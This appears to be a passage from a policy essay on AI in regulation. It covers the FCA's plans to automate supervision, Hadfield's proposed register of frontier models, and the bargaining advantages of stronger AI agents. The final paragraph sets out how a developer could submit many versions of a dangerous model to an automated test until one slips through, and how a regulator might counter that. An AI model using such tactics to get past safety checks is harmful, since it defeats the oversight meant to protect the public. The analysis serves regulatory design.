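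In October the FCA said it planned to become an "agentic regulator" and automate more of its supervision, according to Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision*. EconoTimes' *U.K. Watchdog Weighs AI Assistance for Regulatory Case Reviews* reported that later that month its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, suggested in a draft speech that AI agents could help staff review cases and spot gaps in intelligence, while specialists would still make the difficult judgements. These are plans and recommendations, so they do not yet show whether AI helps the FCA catch more misconduct or only handle documents faster.

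The FCA reminded firms in November that they and their senior managers remain responsible for meeting their obligations when they use AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A bank therefore cannot blame its software. However, Reed and colleagues argue that a bank may know little about faults introduced by the model's developer or another supplier, so regulation should also cover those companies. Microsoft funded their research, but this conclusion would add to its own duties as a seller of AI systems.

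### Who gains more from AI?

The side with better data has the advantage in proposing thresholds. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, points out that regulators can usually buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, while much of the knowledge about frontier models stays inside the companies that build them. A company that gives a weaker AI system its full records may get a better proposal than an official who gives an excellent system only published test results.

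Gillian Hadfield, who helped to devise regulatory markets, proposes a compulsory register to narrow this gap. Developers would tell the government confidentially how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run, and what they knew about a model's abilities and risks. Commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered, so the government could halt its use by suspending the registration. Registration would not require a model to pass any test. It would give officials' AI systems better information to analyse, but developers would still write the disclosures, so officials would need other evidence to find omissions.

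In bargaining, computing power and access to the best models matter more. Krier compares agents to phones, since a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The comparison may not hold for long negotiations, where a richer party can pay for a stronger model and let it examine thousands more strategies. Krier suggests publicly funded vouchers so that poorer people can use agents. A small country negotiating with an AI company would have a similar problem and might have to rent its agent from that company.

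Automated compliance will probably help firms first, because they can use it to cut their own costs without waiting for a regulator to change anything. The state benefits if firms submit records in a form that its systems can check, and if it can compare many firms at once. Firms can also use automated tests to practise getting a dangerous model approved. Suppose a tool misses 1% of dangerous models, and a developer may test as many versions of one as it likes. If each version has an independent 1% chance of passing, testing 100 versions gives the developer a 63% chance that at least one passes, for $1 million in fees. Repeated attempts would help less if the tool reacted to all the versions in the same way. A regulator can limit this advantage by recording every attempt and keeping part of the final test secret, but it needs its own computing power to run that test.
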